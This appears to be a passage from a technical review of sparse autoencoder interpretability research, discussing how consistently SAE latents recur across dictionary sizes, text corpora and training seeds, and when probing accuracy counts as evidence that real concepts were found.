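Peng and colleagues found much more agreement in two large text-embedding models. About 70 percent of the concept vectors in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their vectors. For PCA components, the overlap was at most 15 percent and usually close to zero.

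Their figures don't contradict the 30 percent for Llama. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has room mainly for common concepts, which should be stable according to the theory, while most latents in a dictionary of 131,000 represent rarer ones. Peng and colleagues also compared only the concept vectors to get the percentages above, whereas Paulo and Belrose required the encoder to match as well. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by their activity instead, the results were similar, with 60 to 66 percent persisting in every larger SAE and 22 to 61 percent shared between collections of text. Most plausibly, SAEs find a reproducible core of common concepts and many rarer ones that vary between runs.

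### Accuracy as evidence of discovery

A score is evidence of real concepts only to the extent that an SAE that found them is more likely than a control to produce it. At the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, one-latent accuracy had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the frozen decoder. If the scores are roughly normal, the frozen decoder is about twice as likely as the trained SAE to produce a score of 0.70, while the trained SAE is about four times as likely to produce 0.72, so a score of 0.72 is weak evidence of discovery. With five latents, the two sets of scores overlap far less, so the same experiment is more informative.

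Repeated training can detect failures that other tests miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still get high scores for their descriptions, but hardly any reappeared across runs. A researcher who wants to claim that a classifier's concepts belong to the network could therefore train the dictionary several times and check whether the latents the classifier relies on reappear. The researcher could then change those latents and see whether the network's own predictions change, to test whether the network uses them, which a classifier trained on frozen embeddings cannot show.
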